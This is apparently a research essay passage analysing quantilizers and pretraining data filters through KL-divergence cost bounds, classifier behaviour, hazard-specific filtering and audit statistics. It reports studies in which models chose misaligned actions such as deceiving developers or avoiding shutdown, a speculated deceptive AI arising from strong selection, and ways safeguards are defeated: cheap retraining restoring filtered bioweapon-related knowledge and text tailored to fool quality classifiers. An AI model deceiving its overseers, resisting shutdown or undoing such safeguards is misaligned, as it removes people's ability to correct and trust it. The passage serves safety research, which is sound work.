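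A gap of 10 nats also gives almost no assurance that the total variation distance (TV) is small. If the error consists of many small, independent mistakes spread evenly over the tokens, the TV over whole texts is about 0.97. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.001 this way would require a gap of at most two millionths of a nat for the entire text.

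Nobody could confirm that a model had come within 0.01 nats per token of the unavoidable loss, as in the example. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate that loss at 0.317 nats per byte on recent web text, but they also consider values from 0.260 to 0.334. At about 4.7 bytes per token, that range is 0.35 nats per token wide, about 35 times the gap in the example. Chen and colleagues explain that nobody can measure the gap directly because that would require the true probability of each text.

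KL divergence can be large even when TV is small. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million under P_A and never appears in the training data, a model might give it a probability of zero. KL(P_A‖M) is then infinite, but TV can be as small as one in a million.

Theory also offers some hope that errors need not accumulate over long texts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation with log loss can need no more demonstrations for long sequences than for short ones if the total payoff has a fixed range. Their main results assume that one of the models under consideration matches the demonstrator exactly. Language models probably don't meet this condition, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate part of the loss gap to limited model size.

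Chen and colleagues found something similar in a graph-reasoning task. Their trained models' KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but a measure they call coverage did not get worse. Coverage measures the share of correct text that a model makes at least N times too rare. When that share is small, best-of-n sampling can find good answers. But a model can have excellent coverage and still produce the disastrous text once in 1,000 outputs, because coverage does not measure which texts are too common.

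Most of a model's errors are harmless, which helps more. A model that misplaces commas may have a TV near 1 over exact texts but near 0 over the texts' effects. As with KL divergence, sorting texts into categories cannot increase TV, so the bound needs only the TV over kinds of effects.

Measuring even that takes a lot of reading. An auditor who checks 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000. If the harm appears in none of 3,000 outputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below one in 1,000, but a 0.01-quantilizer could still raise that rate to as much as 10%.

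### Prompts unlike the training text

A model's errors are likely to be worst where it has had the least to learn from. Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of a demonstrator's behavior and gives more weight to simpler ones. In a situation unlike any in its data, the imitator assigns some probability to simple behavior that the demonstrator would never show, because it cannot rule that behavior out. An optimizer can exploit this.

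They proved that in such a situation an optimizer can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. The limit depends on how briefly the goal, the new situation and one further number in the proof can be described, not on how safe the demonstrator was. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

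Cohen and colleagues then tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it further using reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, and found that the trained model exploited the fact that the original still gave simple behaviors some probability. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. To address the problem, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

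The theorem is about limits on KL divergence, but quantilizers have the same weakness. If an imitator gives a 1% probability to something its demonstrator would never do, and that behavior scores highest, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it every time.

If the filter removed most of the text on a prompt's subject, the local retained fraction is low, so the filter's multiplier is high. The model has also had little text on that subject to learn from. For example, FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut entertainment's share of the text from 8.1% to 1.6%. The next section discusses whether the retained pages are more or less harmful than the removed ones.

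### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

Carey tested what happens when a quantilizer only approximates its target. In a small-scale version of training on filtered text, Carey took recordings of people playing simple games, kept the top-scoring fraction, and trained neural networks to imitate it.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Score used for ranking | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
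| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | How quickly the car reaches the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a hopping robot leans forward | How long and how far it hops |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Carey compared quantilizers that kept 50%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the demonstrations with a network that imitated all of them and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score. The maximizers scored well but had poor true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball trapped. The quantilizers had better true performance in all three environments.

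The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that kept the top 1% performed much better than the imitator, but the less selective ones did not improve on it by much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Taylor's guarantee requires that the hidden effects are never positive. Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets this condition, so Carey expected quantilizers to do best there, but they did best in Hopper. In Video Pinball, keeping a smaller fraction selected demonstrations with higher game scores, but the networks trained on them did not score clearly higher.

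Carey names two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the system has only a sample from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. Both errors must have been large in the Video Pinball and Hopper experiments. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about four games for Video Pinball and 38 attempts for Hopper. In Hopper, the networks also moved each joint by the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling one. Averaging can produce a movement that no person made, which the cost bound does not cover.

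Carey's results are better evidence about small sets of demonstrations, such as those developers use to fine-tune a model for one task, than about pretraining, because a pretraining corpus is far larger. Even the 3% of entertainment text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept came to about 480 million tokens.

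## Does filtering raise or lower the hidden cost?

Filtering can do either, because the retained fraction only limits how far the hidden cost can rise. A filter that keeps a tenth of raw text could make the average harm of the text ten times higher or remove the harm completely, and the KL divergence would be 2.30 nats in both cases. Ordinary quality filters let through much harmful text, sometimes more than its share. Filters aimed at one hazard can keep nine-tenths of the text, use about a tenth of a nat, and still remove most of what a model would have learned about that hazard. Most of this evidence is about what models can do, and much less is about harm.

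### The cost ratio

The *filter's cost ratio* ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the expected hidden cost of the filtered text divided by that of the raw text:

ρ = (expected c under P_A) / (expected c under P)

Let h be the share of the raw text's total hidden cost that comes from texts the filter keeps. Those texts make up a fraction q1 of the raw text, so

ρ = h / q1

Since h is between 0 and 1, ρ is between 0 and 1/q1. ρ is above 1 if the kept texts are more harmful on average than the removed ones, and below 1 if they are less harmful. The filter's KL divergence, log(1/q1), is the logarithm of ρ's highest possible value, so it measures only the worst case.

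Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 raw documents are harmful, that each does one unit of harm, and that a filter keeps 10,000 of the 100,000. The table shows three kinds of harm that this filter might treat differently. The last column gives the highest level the harm could reach after a later 0.1-quantilizer, as a multiple of its level in the raw text.

| Kind of harm | What the filter does | Harmful documents kept | Harmful share of filtered text | ρ | Ceiling after a 0.1-quantilizer |
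|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams in garbled text | Removes most of it | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harm unrelated to the classifier's score | Ignores it | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Dangerous advice in a clear, helpful style | Concentrates it | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |

The general bound, 1/(q1 × q2), is 100 in all three rows. A developer who knew ρ could use ρ/q2 instead, which is never higher and can be far lower.

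Real text contains many harms, and the overall ρ is the average of their individual ρ values, weighted by each harm's share of the raw cost. If scams caused 80% of the cost and dangerous advice the other 20%, the overall ρ would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.08. The filter would roughly double the total cost even though it removes nearly all of the more common harm.

For a known harm, ρ is fairly easy to estimate. The developer collects examples from the crawl, runs the filter on them, and divides the share it keeps by q1. If a filter with q1 = 0.1 keeps 300 of 1,000 equally harmful examples, ρ is about 3. The developer doesn't need to know how common the harm is, which is usually hard to estimate. This method doesn't work for harms that nobody has thought of, so the only safe figure for those is 1/q1.

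### What a quality classifier selects for

A typical quality classifier learns to tell a reference set of good documents from the crawl. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out how an ideal classifier of this kind would rank text. If R(x) is the probability of text x in the reference set and P(x) its probability in the crawl, the score is

s(x) = R(x) / (R(x) + P(x))

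The score rises with the ratio R(x)/P(x), so the classifier ranks texts by how many times more likely they are in the reference set than in the crawl. If one text appears 100 times per million documents in the reference set and 50 times per million in the crawl, its ratio is 2. A text that appears 3 times per million in the reference set and once per million in the crawl has a ratio of 3, so it ranks higher, although the first text is 33 times as common in the reference set. A harmful kind of text can therefore score well even if it is rare in the reference set, as long as it is even rarer in the crawl.

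An ideal classifier would at least tie the harm in the filtered text to the harm in the reference set. If the filter keeps texts whose ratio is at least τ, then P(x) is at most R(x)/τ for every kept text. Dividing by q1 gives

P_A(x) ≤ R(x) / (τ × q1)

so the filtered text's expected hidden cost is at most 1/(τ × q1) times the reference set's. With τ = 2 and q1 = 0.1, the multiple is 5. That could be a useful guarantee, because people can read a small reference set and can't read the crawl. It weakens once the filter becomes very strict, though. The multiple can't be lower than one divided by the share of the reference set that would pass the filter itself, so if only a twentieth would pass, the multiple is at least 20.

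Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar drift away from the reference set in real models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (reasoning written by language models), KnowledgePile (specialized web pages), mathematical web pages, and ARC-Easy (simple science questions from a test). For each set, they varied the share of text the filter kept and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. They always kept enough text to train each model without repeating any.

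Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, although the strictest filters based on mathematical pages lowered it. But Nait Saada and colleagues found that, except when ARC-Easy was the reference set, prediction of the reference set improved at first and then got worse as the filter tightened. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, models trained with the strictest filters predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

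To see why, they sorted KnowledgePile's documents into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. In effect, the filter discarded the part of the reference set that looked like ordinary web text. Discarding that part seems to help on benchmarks. In another experiment, they used a filtered fifth of the corpus as a new, much larger reference set, then filtered the corpus again to match it. A model trained on the top 1% from the second round reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set.

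So even if the reference set is harmless, a developer can't assume that the filtered text is too. The strictest filters keep text that resembles only part of that set, and nobody chose that part for its safety.

In 2021, Gao reported early evidence that strict filtering can hurt model performance. Gao used the GPT-3-style soft filter to build training sets of 40 gigabytes each, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. A shortage of text could not explain the fall, because every training set was the same size. Gao suggested that the cause was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they select hard on it. As a check, Gao measured how much of the filtered text looked like books. That share stayed roughly level until the filter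 was discarding about 60% of documents, and then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier.

Later work suggests that the turning point depends on the classifier and the reference set. Li and colleagues got their best results by keeping only a tenth of the text, and most of the filters in the Apple and Oxford study kept improving accuracy as they got stricter. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the turning point also depends on computing power, since their larger models did best with no filter. None of these experiments measured hidden cost, and a change in a model's reading test score doesn't necessarily mean a change in how dangerous it is.

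### Style and substance

Real classifiers fall short of the ideal one partly because they respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5.

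| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

At the usual cutoff of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, failed as written but passed after rewriting. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose after rewriting in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

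Some of the error comes from the language model whose ratings the classifier learned to imitate. When master's students rated 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the sample was not random. The rewriting model may also have changed some of the content despite its instructions.

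A false or dangerous claim can pass the filter because of its writing style. If harmful advice on the web is mostly badly written, ρ is below 1. If much of it imitates an encyclopedia or a helpful expert, ρ is above 1. ρ can also change over time. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people who want to influence models could tailor their text to the classifier. If all of that text got through, its ρ would be 1/q1. Language models make it easy to polish text this way, so style is probably a weaker sign of substance than it was when developers designed these filters.

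### How much harmful text gets through quality filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide figures that give a value of ρ directly. They flagged harmful sentences with word lists and classifiers, then checked how many of them survived quality filtering. A quality classifier trained on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, removed 45% of all sentences but left 69.3% of the flagged ones. That gives

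ρ = 0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26

where the ceiling was 1/0.55 = 1.82. The filter made flagged sentences about a quarter more common. This counts every flagged sentence as equally harmful, and the flags are imperfect. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the methods they used for flagging removed text about women more than text about any other group, so some flagged sentences may do no harm at all.

In another case, ρ reached its ceiling. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a set of English and French language models, describes what DCLM's classifier does with questions from MMLU and GSM8K, two standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. It ranks every one of them in the top 5% of documents. If copies of those questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps the top 5% makes them 20 times as common in the training data, so ρ = 1/q1 = 20. (This assumes that the web pages with leaked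 questions score as well as the questions do by themselves.)

Leaked test questions do mild harm, mainly by leading developers to overestimate their models. But they are a hidden cost in the strict sense, because the classifier's score doesn't measure them and nobody designed the classifier to favor them. It had learned to give high scores to text that looks like a question with a good answer. Dangerous advice in that form would probably score high too, though nobody seems to have measured how high.

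In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied what models write after training on filtered text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of two corpora, including C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl. They filtered by quality using the classifier from Google's PaLM and GLaM language models, and by toxicity using Perspective API, which scores text for insults, threats, profanity and similar content.

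Quality filtering made the models better at answering questions and recognizing toxic text, but it also made them write more toxic text when prompted. Toxicity filtering reduced the toxic text they wrote but made them worse at question answering and at recognizing toxicity. For example, a quality filter that kept 91% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, and a toxicity filter that kept 61% lowered them by 2.7%.

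Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between documents that the quality classifier rated high and low, so a concentration of toxic text doesn't appear to explain why the trained models behaved worse after quality filtering. Measured by average toxicity score, ρ was close to 1. Removing the *highest*-quality documents also increased toxic output, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that a single quality score can't explain the pattern.

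Books may be part of the reason, because they combine high quality scores with strong language and sexual content. When Longpre and colleagues removed books from the other corpus, their measure of toxic output fell by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. The prompts may also matter, because they were designed to provoke toxic replies, and the filter's effect on such prompts may differ from its corpus-wide effect. Whatever the reason, the filter changed the model's behavior even though the corpus-wide ρ was 1.

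### Filters aimed at one hazard

A developer worried about a particular subject can remove text about it and keep nearly everything else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed technical terms from papers on related biology and removed every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text. On questions about the filtered subject, with the answer choices scored separately, filtering lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, where guessing would give 25%. When the model could compare the choices side by side, accuracy fell less, from 43.0% to 35.4%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2%.

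Several groups have since run similar experiments. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences instead of text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The table gives the divergence each filter used and the effects it had. The protein results come from models with 650 million parameters, and the medical results from models with about a billion.

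| Study | Removed | Share removed | log(1/q1), in nats | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents with biothreat terms | 8.42% | 0.088 | Accuracy 36.3% → 24.4% | MMLU accuracy 44.9% → 43.2% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.001 | Loss on viral proteins up 0.102 | Loss on other proteins almost unchanged |
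| Maiwald and colleagues | All viral proteins and close relatives | 4.8% | 0.049 | Loss on viral proteins up 0.161 | Loss on other proteins almost unchanged |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Most medical documents | 20% | 0.22 | Loss on medical questions up 1.27 | General loss down 0.02 |

(The losses are also in nats, but they measure how badly a model predicts some text or sequence. They can't be added to the filter's divergence or compared with it.)

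These filters can greatly reduce dangerous text with little divergence because ρ can fall much further than it can rise. With q1 = 0.916, as in *Deep Ignorance*, ρ can't exceed 1.09, but it can be as low as zero. If the filter caught 95% of the dangerous text, ρ for that text would be 0.05/0.916 = 0.055, an 18-fold reduction with a KL divergence of only 0.088 nats. The divergence is small because removing a rare kind of text hardly changes the probability of anything else. A quality filter that keeps a tenth of the text could achieve the same reduction, but it could also raise some other harm tenfold.

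The filter can target individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid only the medical tokens and left the rest of each document in place. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, training on unfiltered text would have matched the filtered model's performance on medical text with 1/7,000 of the compute. For a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues also found larger effects in larger models.

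A model can still learn from the small amount of text a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can also learn dangerous skills from harmless data that passes filters. If they can, the trained model could remain dangerous even when a filter's ρ for the text is close to zero.

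Anyone who can retrain the model can also restore the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost less than $100, and they restored their own models' performance for less than $80. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model at predicting them. When they also trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed about 2.1 million.

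These attacks matter most when developers publish a model's weights. A developer who runs a quantilizer on an unmodified model has more reason to worry about information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked knowledge of the removed subject but still answered questions about it well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

### Missing knowledge and harmful behavior

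A model that knows less about a hazard is not always less harmful. If the hidden cost is someone using the model to help make a weapon, the model's ignorance should lower it, though nobody has measured by how much. Maiwald and colleagues say that they tested capability and that no benchmark yet converts their results into biological risk.

Filtering can raise the hidden cost if that cost is bad advice. Rathi and Radford asked their models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. Models trained with token filtering gave correct answers about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. That is a success if medicine stands for weapons research, but for a patient who trusts the answers, it is the harm described in the medical-advice example. Refusing to answer would avoid that harm, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered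 model did. So the same filter can lower one hidden cost and raise another, and the net effect depends on what people ask and on the model's later training.

Behavior that requires no special knowledge may be harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two experiments from 2025 in which models trained on text without toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior, even after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but may not work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

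A later experiment suggests that filtering can weaken some tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI systems and fiction about menacing machines, which made up 9.30% of the pretraining data. They then gave 6.9-billion-parameter models short scenarios in which an AI assistant had to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model, and 22% of the time on another, compared with 40%.

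If every misaligned choice counts as one unit of harm, the ratios of filtered to unfiltered harm are 0.69 and 0.55. The filter used 0.098 nats, which puts the ceiling on ρ at 1.10. These ratios come close to measuring ρ on a model's outputs instead of its training text, although choosing an action in a quiz is much easier than carrying it out.

Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues left the training data unfiltered and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, making up about 1% of the data. Misaligned choices fell to 9% and 6%. The cost bound can't account for this improvement, because the synthetic documents may have had zero probability in the raw text. Their multiplier could therefore be infinite, so their safety needs separate evidence.

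When Tice and colleagues instead added documents about AI systems behaving badly, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and did not change on the second. They then trained all the models further, in the same way, to follow instructions and answer safely. After that, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action less often on the first set of questions than the model trained without them.

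## Should a cost bound be stated relative to the raw or the filtered text?

Either is valid, and the better choice depends on whether developers' evidence that harm is rare comes from the raw or the filtered text. If they have read a sample of the filtered text and found nothing wrong, only the later quantilizer can multiply the frequency of any harm they missed. If they rely on the observation that people seldom write dangerous things, their evidence is about the raw text, so the bound must also include the filter's multiplier.

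### Two bounds that are both true

When a quantilizer with fraction q2 runs on text from a filter with retained fraction q1, its outputs Q satisfy two bounds:

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under P) / (q1 × q2)

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under P_A) / q2

If someone knew both expected costs exactly, the second bound would never be higher than the first. The filter can multiply expected cost by at most 1/q1, so

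expected c under P_A ≤ (expected c under P) / q1

Dividing both sides by q2 shows that the second bound equals the first multiplied by h, the share of the raw text's total hidden cost that comes from texts the filter keeps. If those texts account for half of the cost, the second bound is half the first, and the two are equal only if they account for all of it.

Nobody knows the expected cost of raw or filtered text exactly, so developers rely on upper bounds, which they obtain differently for each. The raw bound can be so much lower that dividing it by q1, the fraction of text the filter retains, still gives a tighter bound on the filtered text's expected cost than bounding that cost directly.

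### An audit and a track record

In the earlier example of a 0.01-quantilizer that runs on DCLM-Baseline text, q1 is 0.021 and the combined multiplier is 4,760. For simplicity, the hidden cost here is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for any other, so the expected cost is the share of texts that are harmful.

If an auditor reads 10,000 random documents from the filtered text and finds no harm, the true rate of harm may still be above zero. Medical researchers handle this with the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30. If an event never occurs in n cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no events is about e^−3, or 5%. So, with 95% confidence, the harmful share of the filtered text is at most 3 in 10,000, and the quantilizer can raise it to at most 3%.

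Suppose long experience suggests that the harmful share of raw text is at most one in a million. Multiplying that by 4,760 gives a limit of 0.48%, which is much tighter than the audit's. If experience supports only a bound of one in 10,000, the limit is 48%, and the audit's is much tighter.

| Evidence | Limit on harmful share | Later cost multiplier | Limit on harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
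| Raw track record of one in a million | 0.0001% | 4,760 | 0.48% |
| Clean audit of 10,000 filtered documents | 0.03% | 100 | 3% |
| Raw track record of one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 4,760 | 48% |
| Clean audit of 10,000 raw documents | 0.03% | 4,760 | None (143%) |

The track record and the filtered audit give the same limit when the track record is about one in 160,000.

The last row shows why auditing raw text is a poor choice for this purpose. An auditor who read 10,000 raw documents would find only about 210 that pass the filter, and about two of those would also pass the quantilizer and so be the kind of document the system produces. Reading filtered documents is 48 times as efficient, so a bound that starts from the raw text is worth having only if the evidence about raw text covers more documents than any audit could.

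Since both bounds are true, a developer can use whichever is smaller. But if two limits each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. A developer who wants to pick the smaller one after seeing both, and still be 95% confident, should calculate each at 97.5%. This raises the audit's limit from 3% to 3.7%, but track records seldom come with a confidence level to adjust.

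A developer can also choose raw or filtered text separately for each kind of harm and add the resulting bounds. Suppose auditors can recognize scams but not some subtler harm, and the raw track record is one in 10,000 for scams and one in a million for the subtler harm. The audit limits scams to 3% of outputs and the track record limits the subtler harm to 0.48%, so the total is at most about 3.5%.

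### What each kind of evidence can miss

When a drug trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If an auditor recognizes only half of all harmful documents, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, and the limit on outputs doubles to 6%. Some harms can't be recognized by reading a document, such as those of a sensible-looking investment tip that might do damage only when thousands of people follow it at once.

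A track record can cover such harms, because their consequences have had time to appear, but only if somebody notices the consequences and traces them back to the text. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against estimating the frequency of such effects from spontaneous reports and recommends the rule of three instead, even though this can make an effect look more common than it is. In the example above, the one-in-a-million track record gives a limit about six times lower than the audit's, but that advantage would disappear if people traced fewer than a sixth of the harms.

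Neither bound is useful for common kinds of harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes an audit of 3 million web pages that used a prompted language model to label harmful content. It classed 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 3.9% of pages in FineWeb and 2.11% in C4, which are both filtered versions of the crawl. If 3.9% of the filtered text is toxic, a 0.01-quantilizer could return only toxic text without violating its bound. To guarantee that at most 10% of outputs are toxic, the quantilizer would have to keep the top 39%, so it would do very little selection.

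Rare harms can matter a great deal when a system has many users. Even without a quantilizer, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model shows the harmful behavior on each test query, instead of only recording whether it did. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behavior for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This method could reveal risks that a clean audit misses, but it is an extrapolation and doesn't give the kind of guarantee that the rule of three does.

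### The case for counting from the raw text

People usually trust a quantilizer's base distribution because humans rarely do catastrophic things. But that observation is about unselected behavior. It doesn't apply to the tenth of behavior that a classifier rates highest, just as the accident rate of all drivers doesn't apply to the fastest tenth.

Suppose a developer searches ten billion documents for the one with the highest score and trains a model to reproduce it. The model's KL divergence from the raw text is about 23 nats, and its cost multiplier is ten billion. Relative to the filtered text, the divergence is zero and the multiplier is 1, because the model reproduces its training data exactly. A bound stated only relative to the filtered text would therefore be the same for this maximizer as for a model that perfectly imitates unfiltered text.

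Less extreme versions are realistic. One commenter on Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, suggests training a student model on filtered data to avoid the extra computation of quantilization. If the student learns perfectly from the top 1% of another model's outputs, a single sample from it has the same distribution as the output of a 0.01-quantilizer. But relative to the text each model learned from, the multiplier falls from 100 to 1. It falls only because the baseline has changed. The developer saves some computing power, but users get the same outputs with the same harms.

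Another commenter proposes feeding a model's own outputs back into its training, so that its ordinary work gradually improves. Suppose a developer kept the better half of the outputs, retrained the model on them, and did this ten times. The cost multiplier could reach 2^10, or 1,024, relative to the original text, though it would be only 2 at each step relative to the latest training text. Someone in the thread replies that gradual improvement is not very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

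### The case for counting from the filtered text

The model learns from the filtered text, and the removed pages don't directly influence it. If a filter removed every harmful document, a perfect imitator of the filtered text would do no harm, and neither would a quantilizer built on that imitator. The bound relative to the raw text would still be 4,760 times the harm in the crawl. Developers can also read the filtered text, whereas evidence about the raw text tends to be an impression of how people generally behave.

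The raw text is also an arbitrary starting point, since a crawl is itself a selection. If we count every earlier selection, there is no obvious place to stop before random strings of characters.

Stating the bound relative to random strings makes it useless. A document of 3,000 random bytes has log 256 = 5.55 nats of uncertainty per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated 0.317 nats per byte for web text. The divergence of web text from random strings is therefore about 3,000 × (5.55 − 0.317) = 15,700 nats. The DCLM-Baseline filter's 3.86 nats are negligible by comparison. The cost multiplier is at least e^15,700, which has about 6,800 digits. Random strings do almost no harm, but using this bound would require knowing the amount of harm to thousands of decimal places.

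The prompt raises the same difficulty. Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggests modeling systems like GPT-3 as quantilizers whose fraction is the probability that a human would write the prompt, and concludes that any guarantee is very weak because that probability is tiny. If a particular prompt begins one in a trillion human texts, the multiplier is a trillion before the model generates any text. But a developer may have evidence about how people respond to such prompts, for example from records of doctors answering patients' questions. That evidence is about the text that follows a prompt, so the prompt's rarity doesn't weaken it.

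### Is web text a sample of behavior that anyone trusts?

The argument for the raw text depends on the web being a reasonable sample of human behavior, and on human behavior being reasonably safe. MIRI warned in 2015 that quantilization depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. Jermyn sets the demanding standard that a base distribution should never produce a bad output, even when sampled many times. Since nobody can write down such a distribution explicitly, Jermyn considers training a model on human text and prompting it to continue a description of how a good person would accomplish a task.

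A single sample from such a model would probably be about as safe as a person, and no more capable. Even then, the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. The danger grows as the quantilizer becomes more selective. In Jermyn's example of a biology task, more selection might produce a more brilliant biologist than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that quantilizers add little to the underlying model, because making them more powerful also makes them more dangerous.

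The commenter who suggested the student model replies that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that don't imitate anyone. That only works if the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off between safety and selection to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. If so, counting the filter's nats carefully addresses the smaller of the two problems. The count can still be used to calculate how rare harmful text must be in the raw data. With a multiplier of 4,760, limiting harmful outputs to 1% requires the harmful share of the raw text to be below about one in 480,000.

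Another reply is that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Taylor's theorem holds without such a limit, but an audit requires one, because finding no harm in 10,000 documents bounds only the frequency of harm, not its severity.

Web text may also be a poor sample of human conduct for simpler reasons. Novelists and journalists write about murders that were invented or that other people committed, so the rate at which terrible acts appear in text is not the rate at which people commit them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to use language models safely as predictors, lists fiction as one of the challenges, because a request for the definitive textbook on AI safety might produce an April Fools' joke.

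Web pages also don't represent the work that people want from an AI system. In Visokay and colleagues' analysis of the web in August 2026, the two groups of domains with the fewest important links to them held 70.5% of pages. These domains mostly belonged to small businesses, local organizations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. Finding no problems in roofing advertisements is weak evidence about how people answer chemistry questions.

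And many of the pages were not written by humans. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that text written only by humans, even unusual ones, is probably fairly safe to imitate, but that we can't assume the same of text written by AI systems. It also argues that asking for very good work makes an AI author more likely. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one had to involve a computer.

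Quantilizers select for very good work, so they can have the same effect. Suppose 24% of answers are AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for web pages, and the quantilizer's threshold admits one in 100 AI answers but only one in 10,000 human answers. AI systems would have written 97% of the answers that pass. The AI share would only have quadrupled, which is well within the cost bound, but evidence about human behavior would apply to just 3% of what the system produces.

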